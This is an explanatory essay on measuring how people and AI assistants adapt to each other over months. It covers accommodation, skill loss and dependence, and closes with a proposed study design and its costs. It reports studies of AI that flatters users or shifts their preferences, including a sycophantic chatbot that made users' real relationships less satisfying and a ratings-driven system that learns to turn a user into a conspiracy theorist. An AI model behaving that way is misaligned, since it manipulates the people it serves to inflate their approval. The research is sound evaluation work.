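When two people talk, they tend to pick up each other's words and style, usually without noticing. Linguists call this accommodation. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured it for both sides of WildChat conversations in eight languages. If $A$ writes a message and $B$ replies, $B$'s convergence on a feature $t$, such as a particular type of word, is

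$$\text{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1).$$

Here $a^t$ is 1 if the message contains the feature, and $b^t$ is 1 if the reply does. For example, if a chatbot uses negative words in 30% of its replies overall but in 37% of its replies to messages that contain them, its score is 0.07. The score is zero if the chatbot is equally likely to use the feature whether or not the user does.

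| English conversations | Function words, such as "the" and "not" | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT towards its users | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| Users towards ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People towards each other, two datasets | 0.021 to 0.036 | 0.104 to 0.132 |

ChatGPT adapted to its users' function words about twice as strongly as they adapted to its function words, and about three times as strongly for nouns. This imbalance appeared in all eight languages. People adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other.

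Shared topics may explain part of the noun result. A reply to a question about a contract will probably contain the word "contract", even if the writer isn't adapting to anyone. This is less of a problem for function words, which occur in conversations on any topic.

The finding is compatible with the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions after people had moved to shorter ones. A model can constantly reuse words from the latest message and still be poor at the much harder task of noticing that both partners have settled on a short name and then sticking to it.

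Blevins found no consistent rise or fall in convergence from one turn to the next, though even a steady rate could make two speakers' language more similar over a conversation. The study covers single conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it can't show whether what people read from ChatGPT changes how they write the following week. Its formula measures both partners on the same scale, and researchers could apply it to each session of a long study.

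### Brain-interface users who trained for months

The two men with tetraplegia who trained for the Cybathlon race changed much more. Perdikis and colleagues measured how often each racer gave the correct command on the coloured sections of the track. One racer's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 93.8% over 35 training sessions, and the other's rose from 81.9% to 96.8% over 16.

Since the researchers also recalibrated each decoder twice, the brain recordings are better evidence that the men learned. To give commands, the racers imagined moving both hands or both feet, and Perdikis and colleagues measured how clearly the two produced different brain activity. They used the Fisher score, which divides the distance between two averages by their combined spread:

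$$F = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}.$$

If the average signal strength is 5 for hands and 8 for feet, with standard deviations of 3 and 4, then $F = (8 - 5)/\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 0.6$. If the average for feet rises to 9 with the same spread, $F$ rises to 0.8. Recalibrating the decoder can't raise this score directly, because the score is calculated from brain activity, not from the decoder's output. The score rose for both men and kept rising after the final recalibration, when the decoder no longer changed. This is strong evidence that the men themselves learned, although it doesn't show that they needed an adapting decoder to do so.

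The first racer's gain of 40 percentage points also came partly from changes to how he controlled the game. Over the months, the researchers tried four ways of turning his imagined movements into actions in the game, partly following his suggestions. While he was alternating between two of them, his average race time was 130 seconds with the older scheme and 112 with the newer one. He had also taken part in brain-interface studies years before, so the two men started with different experience.

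Perdikis and colleagues had no control group. They suggest that the rival teams can serve as one, because the six that answered a questionnaire had concentrated on training their software. But the teams also had different racers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Competition results are also noisy. The first racer set the record of 90 seconds in the qualifying round, then took 190 seconds in the final later that day and came fourth.

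A later case shows how long such learning can last. Tortora, Beraldo and colleagues (2022), in *Neural correlates of user learning during long-term BCI training*, followed another Cybathlon racer through two training periods totaling about eight months. His average race time fell from 243 to 210 seconds in the first period. He then went a year without using any brain-computer interface. When he returned to the same decoder, his times did not differ significantly from those before the break. By the end of the second period, they averaged 174 seconds.

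The decoder hadn't changed over the break, so the racer must have kept much of his skill. In the experiment by Abu-Rmileh and colleagues, by contrast, people lost accuracy overnight. Those participants had practised for only four days, so skills may become more stable with longer training, though one racer is not enough to establish this. By one measure, the racer's brain activity after the break had returned almost to its starting point, but by another, the frequencies he had trained with showed no significant change.

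#### Why chatbot users changed so much less

When someone uses a brain-computer interface badly, it visibly fails. The racers also had coaches, a game that responded immediately and a competition to prepare for. Zhu and colleagues point out that a chatbot, by contrast, gives a plausible answer to almost any request. A user who gets an acceptable answer has little reason to try phrasing the request differently.

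The studies also measured different things. Command accuracy reflects skill at the task, but sentence length is a weak measure of how well someone works with a chatbot. The analyst could become much better at spotting errors in the assistant's drafts while typing the same request every Friday. So the Copilot data support the conclusion that people left to themselves with a chatbot mostly keep their early habits of using it, but not that people can't learn to work with AI.

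### Practice, novelty and being watched

The racers also played the same game dozens of times, so part of their improvement may be a practice effect, which would have occurred with any partner.

Novelty often has the opposite effect. People may use a new tool eagerly and rate it highly because it is new, then lose interest. If the analyst's enthusiasm fades while she is learning to use her assistant, the two effects could cancel out and leave her ratings flat.

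Ratings can also rise with use. In *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024), 12 people used an AI tool in ten sessions over three weeks to write openings for social media threads about science. They took 4.27 sessions on average to become familiar with the tool, so a one-session test would have ended too soon. Once familiar with it, they rated it 12.1% more useful than before. Most of the increase came from a feature that let them edit the AI's instructions. The tool could also adapt to them by using their earlier openings as examples, but this had no significant benefit. The study had no comparison group, and its participants may have been unusually motivated, since they had agreed to ten sessions.

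People can also think better of an AI because they believe it is adapting, which is a placebo effect. If participants know whether their assistant learns, higher ratings for the learning assistant may partly reflect their expectations. Researchers could instead tell everyone that their assistant may or may not learn from them.

People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. In week one, the analyst might recompute every total because a researcher is recording her screen. By week seven, she might have stopped thinking about the recording and be checking less, which would look just like growing trust in the assistant. Researchers could detect such a decline by watching a comparison group in the same way. Ordinary usage logs are less intrusive, but they can't show what people do outside the chat, such as checking figures in a spreadsheet. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction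 Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists keeping participants and studying them without constant observation among the main difficulties of long studies.

### When the people who do badly leave

Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, can make a useless system look helpful. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant. Over ten weeks, 60 improve by 4 points and stay, while the other 40 get worse by 6 points and leave before the final test. Those who take the final test average a 4-point gain, but the average change across all 100 people is zero.

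| | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 60 | +4 |
| Left | 40 | −6 |
| Everyone | 100 | 0 |

The true average change is

$$\frac{60 \times 4 + 40 \times (-6)}{100} = 0,$$

but researchers who analyse only the remaining participants will report a gain of 4 points. Measuring each person against their own starting score doesn't help. It removes the cohort effect, and it would also have exposed the false gain in the Claude example, where nobody changed. Here, the people who left really did change differently from those who stayed.

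A control group may not help either. Suppose 100 people work with a frozen AI and their scores change in exactly the same way, but all of them stay to the end. Their average change is 0, while the group with the adapting AI shows +4, so the researchers credit the adaptation with 4 points it did not produce.

Zhu and colleagues found that, in real use, people who varied their phrasing more in their first few sessions kept using a chatbot for longer. The users who remain after six months therefore differ from those who left in how much they vary their phrasing, which is the behaviour that a study of adaptation would measure.

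Researchers can at least calculate how far attrition could skew the result. In the example, suppose they know only that the scores of the 40 people who left changed by at most 10 points in either direction. The true average change then lies between −1.6 and +6.4, so they can't tell whether the assistant helped or harmed. If only ten people had left and the other 90 had gained an average of 4 points, the range would be 2.6 to 4.6. It is therefore worth paying people to take the final test even if they stopped using the assistant weeks earlier, and recording why they stopped.

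This makes the length of a study hard to choose, because longer studies usually lose more participants. The right length also depends on what researchers want to measure. Five sessions would have captured most of the change in how WildChat users phrased their requests, but the first Cybathlon racer trained for 35 sessions. A study of an assistant like the analyst's should measure people closely in the first five sessions, when habits form, and then test them less often for months. It should also record people's prior experience, since someone new to one assistant may have used another for years.

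## When can a rising score hide harm to the person?

If researchers score only the work people do with the AI, a rising score can hide harm even when every participant stays until the final test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without a tutor based on GPT-4. Those with the tutor did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it.

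The analyst could be worse off in three ways while her reports improve. She may lose the ability to write them without the assistant. She may grow dependent on it, so that she feels she needs it or turns to it instead of her colleagues. Her preferences may shift towards whatever the assistant does well, leaving her happy with reports she would once have sent back. Complementarity can miss all three harms because its calculation leaves out the person's solo score when the AI performs better alone.

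Mitchell and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an AI model as an intervention and measure its effects on people over time. They point out that current training methods respond to people's immediate preferences and carry no penalty if those preferences get worse over months. They recommend starting with established questionnaires about outcomes such as loneliness and well-being. Software that estimates these outcomes from chat logs is a weaker substitute, since someone who never mentions distress may still feel it.

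### Taking the AI away

A removal test, in which the person works without the AI, can show different things depending on its timing and task.

An immediate test takes place right after the AI is removed. If the analyst writes Friday's report alone and scores 45 instead of her earlier 60, she may have lost skill, or she may just need an hour to find her old spreadsheet formulas. A retention test takes place after a delay. If she is back at 60 after a few weeks of unaided reports, the drop was mostly due to the switch to working alone. A retention test also shows whether gains last, because people can remember something long enough for a quiz and forget it within a week. A transfer test uses a new task, such as a report on staffing. Someone who has memorised the assistant's phrasing for sales reports could do well on the other two tests and badly on this one.

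All these scores need a comparison with people who never had the AI. If the analyst's solo score falls from 60 to 55 over ten weeks, while similar analysts without an assistant improve from 60 to 70, the effect of the assistant is

$$(55 - 60) - (70 - 60) = -15.$$

Of those 15 points, only 5 are skill she has lost, and the other 10 are learning she missed. Beginners mostly risk missing out on learning, while experts have more skill to lose.

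### What people learn while using AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an immediate removal test with 52 software developers. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and half of them had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010), or about 15 percentage points. The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary of the study gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group.

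The AI group was not significantly faster either. It trailed the other group most on questions about finding errors in code. This makes sense because the typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use AI, and about 70% of that group did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3% (p = 0.021). A week later, it was ahead by 3.9 points, though chance could explain that gap (p = 0.068). As a mild test of transfer, the students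 also wrote a second essay without AI, on a new question about the same topic. The essays from the group with access were better by 0.24 standard deviations, also just short of significance (p = 0.083).

Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students with AI access broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for 17% to 22% of the effect. They saw no violations a week later. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. If people take a removal test at home unsupervised, researchers can't be sure they aren't using AI.

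The two trials have a lot in common, including the time limit and a chatbot running GPT-4o, but incentives may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and their pay depended on how well they did. Shen and Tamkin told developers to finish as fast as they could, for a flat fee. Someone with a report due every Friday probably has incentives closer to the developers'.

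People who learned more also tended to use the AI differently. Four developers who left all the coding to the chatbot averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took less than three minutes longer and averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Among the undergraduates, only about six had AI do the work. Their essays were 1.50 standard deviations better than the control group's, but they had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. In both trials people chose how to use the AI, so those who learned more may simply have been keener to learn.

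The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. People who find puzzles hard have more reason to ask for help, so the study uses a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change, but random assignment would be more convincing.

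Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards one way of using the same AI. In four of them, discouraging people from just taking answers raised their later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of these four, the trial by Bastani and colleagues, included a second version of its AI tutor that gave hints instead of solutions.

AI assistance doesn't generally prevent learning. Across 14 other experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on tests without AI (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations. But many of these experiments used systems designed for teaching, so they are a poor guide to what happens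 when people use an ordinary assistant to get through their work.

### Losing a skill people already have

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors used it for some patients and not for others, so the researchers could compare unaided colonoscopies in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

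This result is alarming, but it does not establish that the AI caused the drop. The study had no comparison centres without AI. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more rushed, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors might still have been able to recognise a growth but become less attentive when the AI was off. A retention test after several weeks without the system would help distinguish lost skill from reduced attention.

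By contrast, the customer-support agents still worked faster during outages of their assistant. They may have learned from its suggested replies, whereas a box around a growth shows a doctor where to look but not why. That might explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

### Is giving up a skill always a harm?

Few people regret being slow at long division. If the assistant raises the analyst's reports from 60 to 80 while her solo score falls from 60 to 40, and she has the assistant for a share $q$ of her reports, her average is better than before when

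$$80q + 40(1-q) > 60, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This is a good trade when the assistant works nearly every Friday. A lower score on a removal test therefore does not prove harm, and subtracting it automatically from the pair's score would be a mistake.

However, the analyst needs some of her skills even when the assistant is working. Shen and Tamkin expect that remembering exact code syntax will matter less in future, but that people will still have to read code, find errors and understand the underlying concepts to check what an AI has written. The AI group in their study had its largest deficit in finding errors. Similarly, the analyst can safely forget her spreadsheet formulas, but she still needs to know what a plausible sales total looks like.

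It's also hard to call the choice reasonable if she doesn't know what she is giving up. Contractor and Reyes asked the students without AI how much using it would have raised their final test scores. They guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the measured effect. Students who were allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points, which was close. People may judge the effects better after trying the AI, but by then they may already have formed a habit.

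Losing a skill can also harm other people. A patient whose adenoma goes unnoticed never agreed to let the doctor hand that skill over to the AI. It would make sense to ask people which skills they are content to hand over, test those separately, and count a loss as harm mainly when they still need the skill to check the AI or when others rely on it.

### Dependence

Dependence on the AI can directly raise a score if the benchmark rewards satisfaction or repeated use. Detecting that dependence requires asking people about their lives outside the chat, as three recent trials did.

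In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine conditions. They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 that covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

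In Fang and colleagues' study, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less, after adjustment for their starting levels. The researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the season could have caused either change.

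The comparisons between conditions are stronger. After adjusting for time spent, people with either voice were less dependent than people with text. But the voices themselves made people talk for longer (6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.35 with text), so the adjustment leaves out any dependence that came from the extra time. Dependence was also first measured after a week of use, so the study can't show how it changed during that week.

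*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that varied the AI's behaviour more precisely, by altering a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Reported intentions to seek AI companionship in future were 5.83 percentage points higher among people who had the relationship-seeking versions. The effect was largest at a moderate setting, so a trial comparing only the two extremes would have underestimated it.

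Behaviour was harder to interpret than intentions. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment partly by whether people said goodbye to the AI. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking versions but also fairly common with the most distant ones, so there was no significant difference on average. People who felt more distress at separation were more likely to want AI companionship later. This could be the start of a cycle in which use creates demand for more use, but the association doesn't prove it.

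*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that was sycophantic (it affirmed whatever the person thought), neutral or challenging. Another group had no AI.

The sycophantic AI did very well on the usual measures. People found it more helpful than the other two, felt better after talking to it and felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. The AI kept no memory between conversations, so this growing feeling reflects a change in the people alone. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they did not spend less time with others. They also came closer to preferring the AI's advice to that of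 friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

These effects are small, and the figures compare the sycophantic AI with a neutral one, so they don't show whether people would have been more satisfied with no AI at all. The measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, though Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it. But in a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A benchmark based on users' choices would have ranked the sycophantic AI first, even though it made their other relationships slightly less satisfying. The simulated month with AI companions in TSJ could not have shown this, because it had no real relationships to measure.

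### Preferences that move towards the AI

At first, the analyst wants a report mainly to explain why sales changed, so she gives explanation a weight of 80% and readability 20%. The assistant writes very clear summaries, but it can't explain much about the change because it knows nothing about her customers. After reading its drafts for ten weeks, she gives explanation a weight of 10% and readability 90%.

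| | Week 1 report | Week 10 report |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 60 | 100 |
| Explanation of why sales changed | 60 | 0 |
| Satisfaction by her current preferences | 60 | 90 |
| Satisfaction by her original preferences | 60 | 20 |

Two correct calculations show opposite trends. The satisfaction she reports each Friday rises from 60 to 90, while the score for the reports, judged by what she wanted at the start, falls from 60 to 20.

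Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that this can happen because of how developers train a system. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the person's preferences at time $t$ and $R_{\theta_t}$ for how they rate the AI's action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. A system that maximises satisfaction at each moment and one that sticks to the original preferences $\theta_0$ pursue different totals:

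$$U_{\text{current}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{original}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps, his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so converting him raises the score. By his original preferences, he would have rated all three −100, for a total of −300. The system can learn to convert Bob without intending to manipulate him, if it finds that doing so leads to higher ratings.

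Keeping to people's original preferences, the obvious remedy, can trap them. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist and later begun to have doubts, the second system would push him back toward his old beliefs. The remedy can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI helps him become one, and he finds that he hates it.

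They compare eight standards in all, and each has a serious weakness.

| Standard for judging the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Their final preferences | Ignores everything they objected to on the way |
| Their original preferences | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The preferences they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
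| Preferences at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | May leave the AI unable to do anything useful |
| Only the next moment's satisfaction | Still allows quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every version of the person must do at least as well as without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last standard is the most cautious. If the analyst would have kept producing reports that score 60 on both qualities without the assistant, her week-10 reports fail it, because they score only 20 by her original preferences. Reports with 70 for readability and 65 for explanation would pass, scoring 66 by her original preferences and 69.5 by her current ones. But the standard rejects any outcome that one version of her would rate as worse, even if that version was wrong.

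The analyst may well have been wrong at the start. Perhaps she learned that her managers never read the explanations and only wanted a clear summary. In that case, her current preferences are better informed, and she is the one who has to live with the reports. Judging the assistant by what she wanted in week one would penalise it for helping her learn. The case for her original preferences is that they formed before the assistant could affect them. If we accept her current preferences without question, any influence strong enough to change her preferences will count as a success.

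Neither standard is good enough alone, so it seems best to report both and look for evidence of why they differ. Studying people who write the same reports without an assistant would show how preferences change anyway. Her managers could say whether they miss the explanations. Researchers could also show her both columns of scores and ask whether she stands by the change, although someone under the assistant's influence might well say yes.

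### Learning what one wants

Some preferences change simply because people see more examples. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) uses the term "criteria drift", taken from Shankar and colleagues, for the way people's standards shift as they look at a model's outputs. After reading a draft that lists the regions alphabetically, the analyst may realise that she wants the biggest changes first. She had never thought about the order before, so her new preference did not replace an earlier one.

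Lee and Kahng's system helps people write instructions for a model. It saves the examples they have judged and tests new instructions against them. A long study could instead ask people to judge a few of their saved examples again. If the analyst now approves a draft she rejected in week one, either her standard has changed or her judgement varies by accident. To measure how consistent she is, the study should also show her a few drafts twice in the same week.

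People may also revise a judgement because they have learned how the advice turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension built to record these revisions. After a conversation with a chatbot about a topic such as travel or homework, BITE asks the user to rate the answer. When the user later opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation, BITE shows the conversation again and asks for a new rating.

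Eight people used BITE for two weeks and produced 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). Ratings of relevance, accuracy and clarity also fell more often than they rose, but not significantly. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied.

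With five qualities tested, a single p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also probably compared averages for each person rather than the 71 individual pairs. Clarity fell in all 29 pairs in which it changed, yet its p-value was 0.068, which is what the Wilcoxon test they used gives when just four differences all point the same way. Averaging is sensible with repeated ratings, but it means that very few people determine the result. They also acknowledge that hindsight bias could affect the later ratings, and that asking people to reflect may itself make them more critical. One participant said that the repeated questions had made the chatbot's flattery more noticeable.

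Still, the method is useful because it gives people time to discover mistakes. It would work much less well for the analyst's change of preferences. Two days after reading a clear report with no explanation, she would probably still like it, and nothing would remind her that she used to want explanations.

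## What would an adequate benchmark look like in practice?

An adequate benchmark would follow real human-AI pairs for months, save copies of the AI as it changes, and test what people can do without it. None of the main benchmarks does all three. The design below is an original example. Nobody has run it, and another team could reasonably choose a different task or timetable.

### The task and the two arms

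Participants write sales reports for a fictional chain of shops, two in each of ten weekly one-hour sessions. The person and the assistant both get the week's figures, but only the person sees a short video in which the chain's managers explain what they want from a report and what happened in the shops that week, such as a delivery strike. The assistant can learn this only from the person. If it had everything it needed, it might soon write better reports alone, and there would be little collaboration to measure.

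In one version of the video, the managers want to know why sales changed. In the other, they want a single page with the totals first. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one version, which later lets them test whether the assistant has adapted to its user.

Graders score each report from 0 to 100 against what the managers asked for, without knowing its week or condition. The weekly figures come in a different random order for each participant, so an easy week can't be mistaken for progress. Researchers also plant a few errors in the assistant's suggestions to measure how often people reject wrong advice. In a dermatology study reanalysed in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the AI was misleading in five of 24 judgements. Over ten weeks, one or two errors per session would be less likely than that rate to make people distrust the assistant.

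In the adaptive arm, the assistant saves notes after each session and reads them before the next. The frozen arm uses the same model without notes. Researchers tell everyone that their assistant may or may not learn from them. A smaller group writes the same reports without AI, so that researchers can measure how much people improve through practice and have a comparison for the removal test.

| When | What participants do | What researchers record |
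|---|---|---|
| Before session 1 | Write one report alone | Solo score, experience with AI, what they value in a report |
| Session 1 | Start with identical copies of the assistant, without notes | The pair's starting score |
| Sessions 2 to 4 | Write reports as usual | Scores, messages, edits, timing, responses to planted errors |
| Sessions 5 to 8 | Switch to a new template, half of each arm in session 5 and half in session 7 | The same, plus the drop in score and the time to recover |
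| Session 9 | Write one report with the first snapshot and one with an adapted assistant | Opening requests and scores for each combination |
| Session 10 | Write a sales report and a staffing report alone | Immediate removal and transfer scores |
| Four weeks later | Write one report alone and one with their usual assistant | Retained skill, and whether old conventions still work |
| After every session | Answer a few questions | A snapshot with its notes, the AI's solo score, model and software versions, other AI use, reasons for absence |

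Staggering the new template leaves half of each arm without it in sessions 5 and 6, and that half shows what would have happened without the change. Everyone still finishes with the same template.

The record has to include the software around the model as well as the model's name. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, at the same reasoning setting, solved 94.9% of the tasks in one agent program and 51.3% in another.

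### The test in session 9

Session 9 uses a version of the four-cell design. People in the frozen arm have no adapted assistant, so for the partner-swap test each borrows one from somebody in the adaptive arm who had the same managers. Half the participants start with the first snapshot and half with an adapted assistant, and nobody tells them which they have.

| | First snapshot | Adapted assistant |
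|---|---|---|
| Person from the frozen arm | Their usual assistant | Somebody else's assistant |
| Person from the adaptive arm | Their assistant without its notes | Their usual assistant |

Everyone has had eight weeks of practice at the task and with an AI, which would not be true in a comparison with newcomers. But a positive joint term would still not establish mutual adaptation. Two of the four cells pair people with the assistant they are used to and the other two don't, so the joint term would also be positive if the notes had changed at random and people had simply got used to the result.

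Researchers need separate evidence that the person adapted and that the AI adapted. To test whether people adapted, they can compare the two arms' first requests in session 9. People write these requests before they see a reply, so the version they are about to use can't affect what they write. If people from the adaptive arm write differently, the cause is their assistants' past adaptation, since people were randomly assigned to the arms.

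To test the AI's side of the adaptation, researchers can give every saved assistant the same figures and the same standard request, then score its draft against the wishes of both sets of managers. If the drafts suit the managers of each assistant's own user better than they suit the other managers, the assistants must have responded to their users, because the managers were also assigned at random.

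If both results are positive, the adaptation is mutual. The joint term then shows whether it improved the pair's work.

### How many people, and at what cost?

Suppose researchers want to detect a joint term of half a standard deviation, using only the first report from session 9 so that each person contributes to one cell. The joint term is a difference of differences. With $n$ people in each of four independent groups and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, its variance is $4\sigma^2/n$. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

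$$n = \frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(0.5\,\sigma)^2} \approx 126.$$

That makes 504 people in total. Comparing just two groups would take 126 people, 63 in each, so testing the joint term requires four times as many people as testing a simple difference of the same size.

If 30% of participants leave, researchers need to recruit 720 people to finish with 504. At $20 an hour, ten sessions cost up to $144,000. The group without AI needs 63 people at the end to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which adds 90 recruits and up to $18,000. The 720 participants would write up to 14,400 reports, and scoring them at five minutes each and $20 an hour would cost up to $24,000. Extra recruits restore the study's precision but don't correct the bias that attrition can cause.

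*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims. That would raise the requirement to about 213 people per group and session payments to about $244,000. This threshold makes sense for a first claim of mutual adaptation, but few academic teams could afford it with four independent groups.

#### What repeated measures save

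Everyone writes a report with both versions in session 9, so researchers can also calculate the difference between each person's two scores and compare the average difference between the two arms. If the two scores correlate at $r$, each arm needs about $126(1-r)$ people at the end of the study. With $r = 0.5$, that is 63 per arm, or 126 in total. To end with 126, researchers would recruit 180 people and pay them up to $36,000 in total, a quarter of the original cost. With $r = 0.7$, they would need 76 people at the end.

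The saving depends on the first report not affecting the second. Someone who has just struggled with an unfamiliar assistant may write unusually detailed requests to the next one. Randomizing the order balances this effect only if it is similar in both arms, which is doubtful here because each arm has a different unfamiliar version.

A safer way to reduce the number of participants is to adjust for each person's score in session 1, when no assistant had any notes. If session 1 and session 9 scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment removes about half the variance in session 9 scores, and the study needs 64 people per group instead of 126.

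### AI keeps improving during the study

Recruitment, ten weekly sessions and a follow-up can easily take six months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), at the evaluation organisation METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI is quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research. METR expresses such progress as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI completes half the time. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the growth over six months amounts to

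$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2,$$

so the best models at the end could handle tasks about three times as long as those at the start.

Estimates of the doubling time from METR's data seem reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put the six-month rise between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The time horizons of individual models were much less certain.

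However, a 3.2-fold rise doesn't mean the assistant will write sales reports 3.2 times as well. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

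Freezing the underlying model gives the clearest comparison, because only the notes then differ between the arms, but the published result will describe an older system. The provider may also withdraw the model halfway through, unless researchers run a copy themselves. The surrounding software will still need repairs, and Long and colleagues list bugs and updates among the practical problems of long studies. Researchers should make any repair in both arms on the same day and log it.

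Allowing model updates during the study is closer to ordinary use. If both arms get each update at the same time, random assignment still keeps the comparison between them fair, but changes in scores over time become hard to interpret. If scores jump in session 8, the cause could be the new model, the pair's learning, or the way the new model reads old notes. In Moghaddam and Alipour's factory example, each update runs alongside the current version before replacing it, and can be rolled back. Researchers could similarly test a new model on saved notes before giving it to participants.

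Overlapping cohorts can separate the effect of an update from that of experience. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to start dates several weeks apart, so that one update reaches some pairs in session 3 and others in session 8. Earlier cohorts pass the same sessions with the old model. The scores might look like this:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in session 3 | 66 | 72 |
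| Pairs in session 8 | 76 | 78 |

The new model adds 6 points for pairs that have barely started but only 2 for experienced ones. The 4-point difference suggests that some of the experienced pairs' habits suited only the old model, but it could also mean that their reports were already good and had less room for improvement.

This needs more people, because each cell contains only part of the sample. For a first study, it seems best to freeze the model for all 720 participants, then run a small cohort later with a newer model. If the later cohort's results were very different, the main finding would apply only to the older model.

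### When the AI alone reaches the ceiling

If the top score is $M$ and the AI scores $A_t$ alone, complementarity cannot exceed $M - A_t$. An assistant that scores 97 out of 100 leaves at most 3 points for the person to add. This limit will shrink faster in the adaptive arm than in the frozen arm, because each week's notes bring its assistants closer to what the managers want. Measured complementarity could then fall just because the assistant had learned well.

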